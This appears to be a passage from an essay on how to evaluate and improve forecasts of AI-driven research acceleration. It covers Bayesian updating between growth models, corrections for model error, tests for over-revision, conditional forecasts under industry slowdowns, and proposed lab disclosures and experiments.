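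Forecasters should also decide in advance how to combine results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averaged over categories of prediction and put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The AI Futures Project had reasons to prefer the lower figure, but choosing a rule beforehand would have left less doubt about that choice.

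### Update on the results

Scores summarise a record, but a forecaster also needs to know how far a new result should shift trust from one model to another. Suppose someone thinks that model X is three times as likely to be right as model Y. X gave a probability of only 4 per cent to something that then happened, and Y gave it 20 per cent. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities:

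$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{4}{20} = \frac{3}{5}$$

The odds of X against Y were 3 to 1 and are now 3 to 5. If one of the two models must be right, the probability of X has fallen from 75 to 37.5 per cent. If X gives a 20 per cent chance of some milestone next year and Y gives 60 per cent, the combined forecast, weighted by each model's probability, rises from 30 to 45 per cent.

This assumes that the observation is accurate. Suppose the evidence is a report that AI has sped up a company's progress by at least 1.7 times, and there is a 10 per cent chance of such a report even if the true speed-up is smaller. The probability of the report is then $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.1 = 13.6$ per cent under X and $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 28$ per cent under Y. The odds move only to about 3 to 2 in favour of X, which remains the more likely model at 59 per cent.

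The AI Futures Project had a similar surprise in November 2026, when METR's study of Anthropic implied a speed-up that the group's forecasts had given a probability of less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched the result, which updated the model's inputs but not their trust in its equations. The result is also evidence against the equations if a rival model had given it a higher probability. It is no reason to put more trust in a forecaster who, like Ryan Greenblatt, had also expected less acceleration than the study implied.

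The probability each model assigns to a result has to be recorded before the result is known, because anyone can build a model afterwards that makes the result look almost certain. Several news stories about the same METR report count as one observation.

### Allow for the model being wrong

Odds between two models can't show that both are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to include that possibility. Their subject was scientific arguments that some catastrophe, such as one caused by a particle collider, is extremely unlikely. Such an argument gives the probability of the event only on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

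$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a growth model gives a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion by some date. A forecaster is 60 per cent confident in the model and would put the chance at 20 per cent if the model turned out to be wrong. The result is

$$0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.20 \times 0.4 = 0.086$$

or 8.6 per cent. Of this, 8 percentage points come from the possibility that the model is wrong. The last two inputs, the 60 and the 20 per cent, are judgements, and the answer depends heavily on them.

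| Confidence in the model | Chance if it is wrong: 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 8.6 per cent | 16.6 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 4.8 per cent | 8.8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |

Ord and colleagues thought the correction mattered mainly for very small or very large probabilities, because the arguments they considered were usually reliable. In their main example, an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The correction raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a million, but would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent. Growth models of AI warrant much less confidence, so the correction matters for moderate estimates too. With the same two judgements as before, it lowers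 Tadepalli's 49 per cent to 37 per cent.

Forecasters can make the judgement about confidence a little less arbitrary by splitting it into parts. Ord and colleagues distinguish the background theory, the particular model built from it and the calculations. Someone might give an 80 per cent chance that research economics is a good enough theory for the question, an 80 per cent chance that the model applies it well enough, and a 95 per cent chance that the code is correct. Multiplying these gives a 61 per cent chance that all three hold. The theory only has to be accurate enough for the question, so the basic growth equation could be good enough to forecast a tenfold gain in efficiency but useless for dating a singularity.

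Calculation errors are common enough to consider when weighting a model's forecast. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

A second model reduces the chance that every available argument is flawed, but by less if it shares the first one's theory. With the figures above, two completely independent models would both be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for two that rely on the same theory.

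### Check whether forecasts move too much

A forecaster who keeps changing their mind may be learning quickly or overreacting to news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that can help tell these apart without anyone having to judge the news itself.

The test starts from the fact that rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who says 50 per cent today but expects to say 60 per cent tomorrow should say 60 per cent now. If today's probability is $p$ and tomorrow's is $q$, the average value of $q$ must therefore be $p$.

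Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by the squared change, $(q-p)^2$, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50 per cent and zero at certainty. Because $q$ averages $p$, the expected movement is

$$E[(q-p)^2] = E[q^2] - p^2$$

The expected fall in uncertainty is

$$p(1-p) - E[q(1-q)] = E[q^2] - p^2$$

The two are equal. On average, rational forecasters change their minds only as much as they become more certain.

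Now take a forecaster who says 50 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 60 per cent. The movement is

$$(0.2-0.5)^2 + (0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$$

Uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24, and the forecaster has moved 25 times as much as that drop would justify on average.

One such sequence is only weak evidence against a forecaster. A perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 50 per cent could drop to 20 and then climb to 60 up to one time in five, depending on what news arrives. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a forecaster whose single sequence starts at 50 per cent and ends in certainty fails the test at the usual 95 per cent confidence level only if total movement exceeds 2.69. For a test that combines many sequences, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 12 sequences like this one.

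They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible reason. Using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, it found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI forecasters see a steady stream of weak evidence, such as each new benchmark score, so they may be prone to overreacting. If Zvi is right that forecasters waited too long before November 2026, that would be an example of reacting too little to strong evidence.

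The test doesn't work on median dates. The AI Futures Project moved its medians later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but this doesn't show that it overreacted. A probability must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so large swings soon suggest overreaction, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be normal for a rational forecaster in some situation. Forecasters who want others to check them should therefore report, at every update, the probability of one fixed event by one fixed date, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028.

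### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

All these tests are harder to apply to conditional forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 because of safety concerns. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If no SAR arrives in 2027, a forecaster could blame the pauses, and critics could reply that the pauses were too short to matter.

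Forecasters can fix this by defining a slowdown in advance. A forecaster might say that the condition fails if any two leading companies stop training their most capable systems for more than 60 days in total. If that happens, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

Even a clear definition leaves a problem, because companies are more likely to slow down when AI is advancing dangerously fast. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. If nobody slowed down, a SAR would arrive in 80 per cent of the fast cases and 20 per cent of the slow ones, or 50 per cent overall. But companies in fact slow down in 60 per cent of the fast cases and 10 per cent of the slow ones. Among the cases that remain for scoring, a SAR arrives only

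$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 38 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. A forecaster who correctly said 50 per cent would look overconfident. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean what would happen if companies were somehow kept from slowing down, or what will happen in the cases where they choose not to.

They can also give an unconditional forecast. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent, and a SAR has a 60 per cent chance of arriving without one and 10 per cent with one, the overall chance is

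$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 45 \text{ per cent}$$

Anyone can score this figure whatever the companies do, but the score depends on both the growth model and the forecaster's understanding of companies and governments.

### What laboratories could publish

Better data would improve all these tests. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that they think AI companies could feasibly make and share.

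| Data | What forecasters could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train AI systems since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | Whether better algorithms depend on larger computers |
| Staff numbers, by seniority and by research or engineering role | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by field and year | How much computing power limits research |
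| Spending on running AI for research | How large a part AI labour plays |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast total research effort is growing |
| Results of autonomous AI on real training problems | How much AI can discover by itself |
| Interviews with staff about where AI is weak | Which research tasks still need people |
| Spending on data, and revenue over time | How strongly AI progress pays for further inputs |

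Spending on AI labour may be the most informative of these. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that each extra ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If AI labour takes 20 per cent of the research budget, each point raises research effort by 3 to 6 per cent.

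AI labour would have to take at least half of the research budget to reach their threshold of 15 per cent per point for self-sustaining acceleration. Even the 9 per cent they inferred from Anthropic employees' reports would require a share of 30 to 60 per cent. A much lower share, if Anthropic published one, would suggest its employees overestimate how much AI helps them. This conclusion would be tentative because the range of 15 to 30 per cent combines two studies of different tasks and older AI systems.

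Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic raised the worry that competitors could learn how to go faster. That is a stronger reason to hide research methods than to hide budget shares or growth rates. A company could also show the underlying figures to an outside assessor, who would publish only the ratios.

### Experiments on returns and substitution

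Forecasters can't answer some questions from historical data, however much of it companies release. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers on language processing as one measure of research effort, but language models also rely on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. They concluded that forecasters would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same records.

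One proposed way to measure how well labour can replace computing power is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour at random. Doing so with human teams is expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead. A still cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

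People who expect an explosion predict that extra labour will help a lot even without extra computing power, while those who expect a bottleneck predict that it will help very little. The next table shows the rate of discovery each side should expect, using $\sigma = 2$ for the first view and $\sigma = 0.5$ for the second. Both calculations give the two inputs equal weights and set $\lambda = 0.5$.

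| Change in inputs | Rate of discovery if labour is a good substitute | Rate of discovery if computing power is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.21 times | 1.15 times |
| Ten times the labour | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
| A hundred times the labour | 5.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Ten times the labour and computing power | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The two views predict almost the same result from doubling the labour, so managers' guesses about a doubling are unlikely to show which view is right. AI labour could make it affordable to test a hundredfold increase. The experiment also needs some teams that get more computing power as well as more labour. If extra labour alone achieved little, the cause could be a shortage of computing power or researchers duplicating one another's work. Increasing both together removes the shortage and shows how much duplication reduces progress.

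Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that compares AI systems of different capability, to measure how much a better system raises research effort. Systems five ECI points apart would be a sensible choice. If the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, the better system should make research about twice as productive, based on a gain of 15 per cent per point ($1.15^5 \approx 2.0$). At the past average of 9 per cent per point, it would make research about 1.5 times as productive.

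Such trials have become hard for METR to run because some developers won't work without AI. METR also says that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. Fewer developers might refuse if the comparison group got an older AI system instead of none. Measuring a team's total output over several months would avoid the problem of overlapping tasks but would need more people and money.

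Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could test this by training AI systems with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If most of the gain came from the new data, as Beren Millidge expects, an explosion driven by software alone would look less likely. Data would look like a weaker constraint if the new algorithms brought most of the gain even on old data.

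Another experiment would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Those who expect an explosion predict that most will, so that AI researchers can make progress with little computing power, while those who expect a bottleneck predict that many will fail at full size. Only a few companies can afford the experiment, because the final comparison requires a training run as large as those of the leading AI systems.

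Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that researchers could still interpret good experiments with a bad model. One reader of their proposal preferred to study the obstacles to automating research, such as AI's need for far more examples than people require. That would help forecasters estimate when AI could take over research, but they would still need the experiments on labour and computing power to measure how much faster research would then go on a fixed stock of chips.
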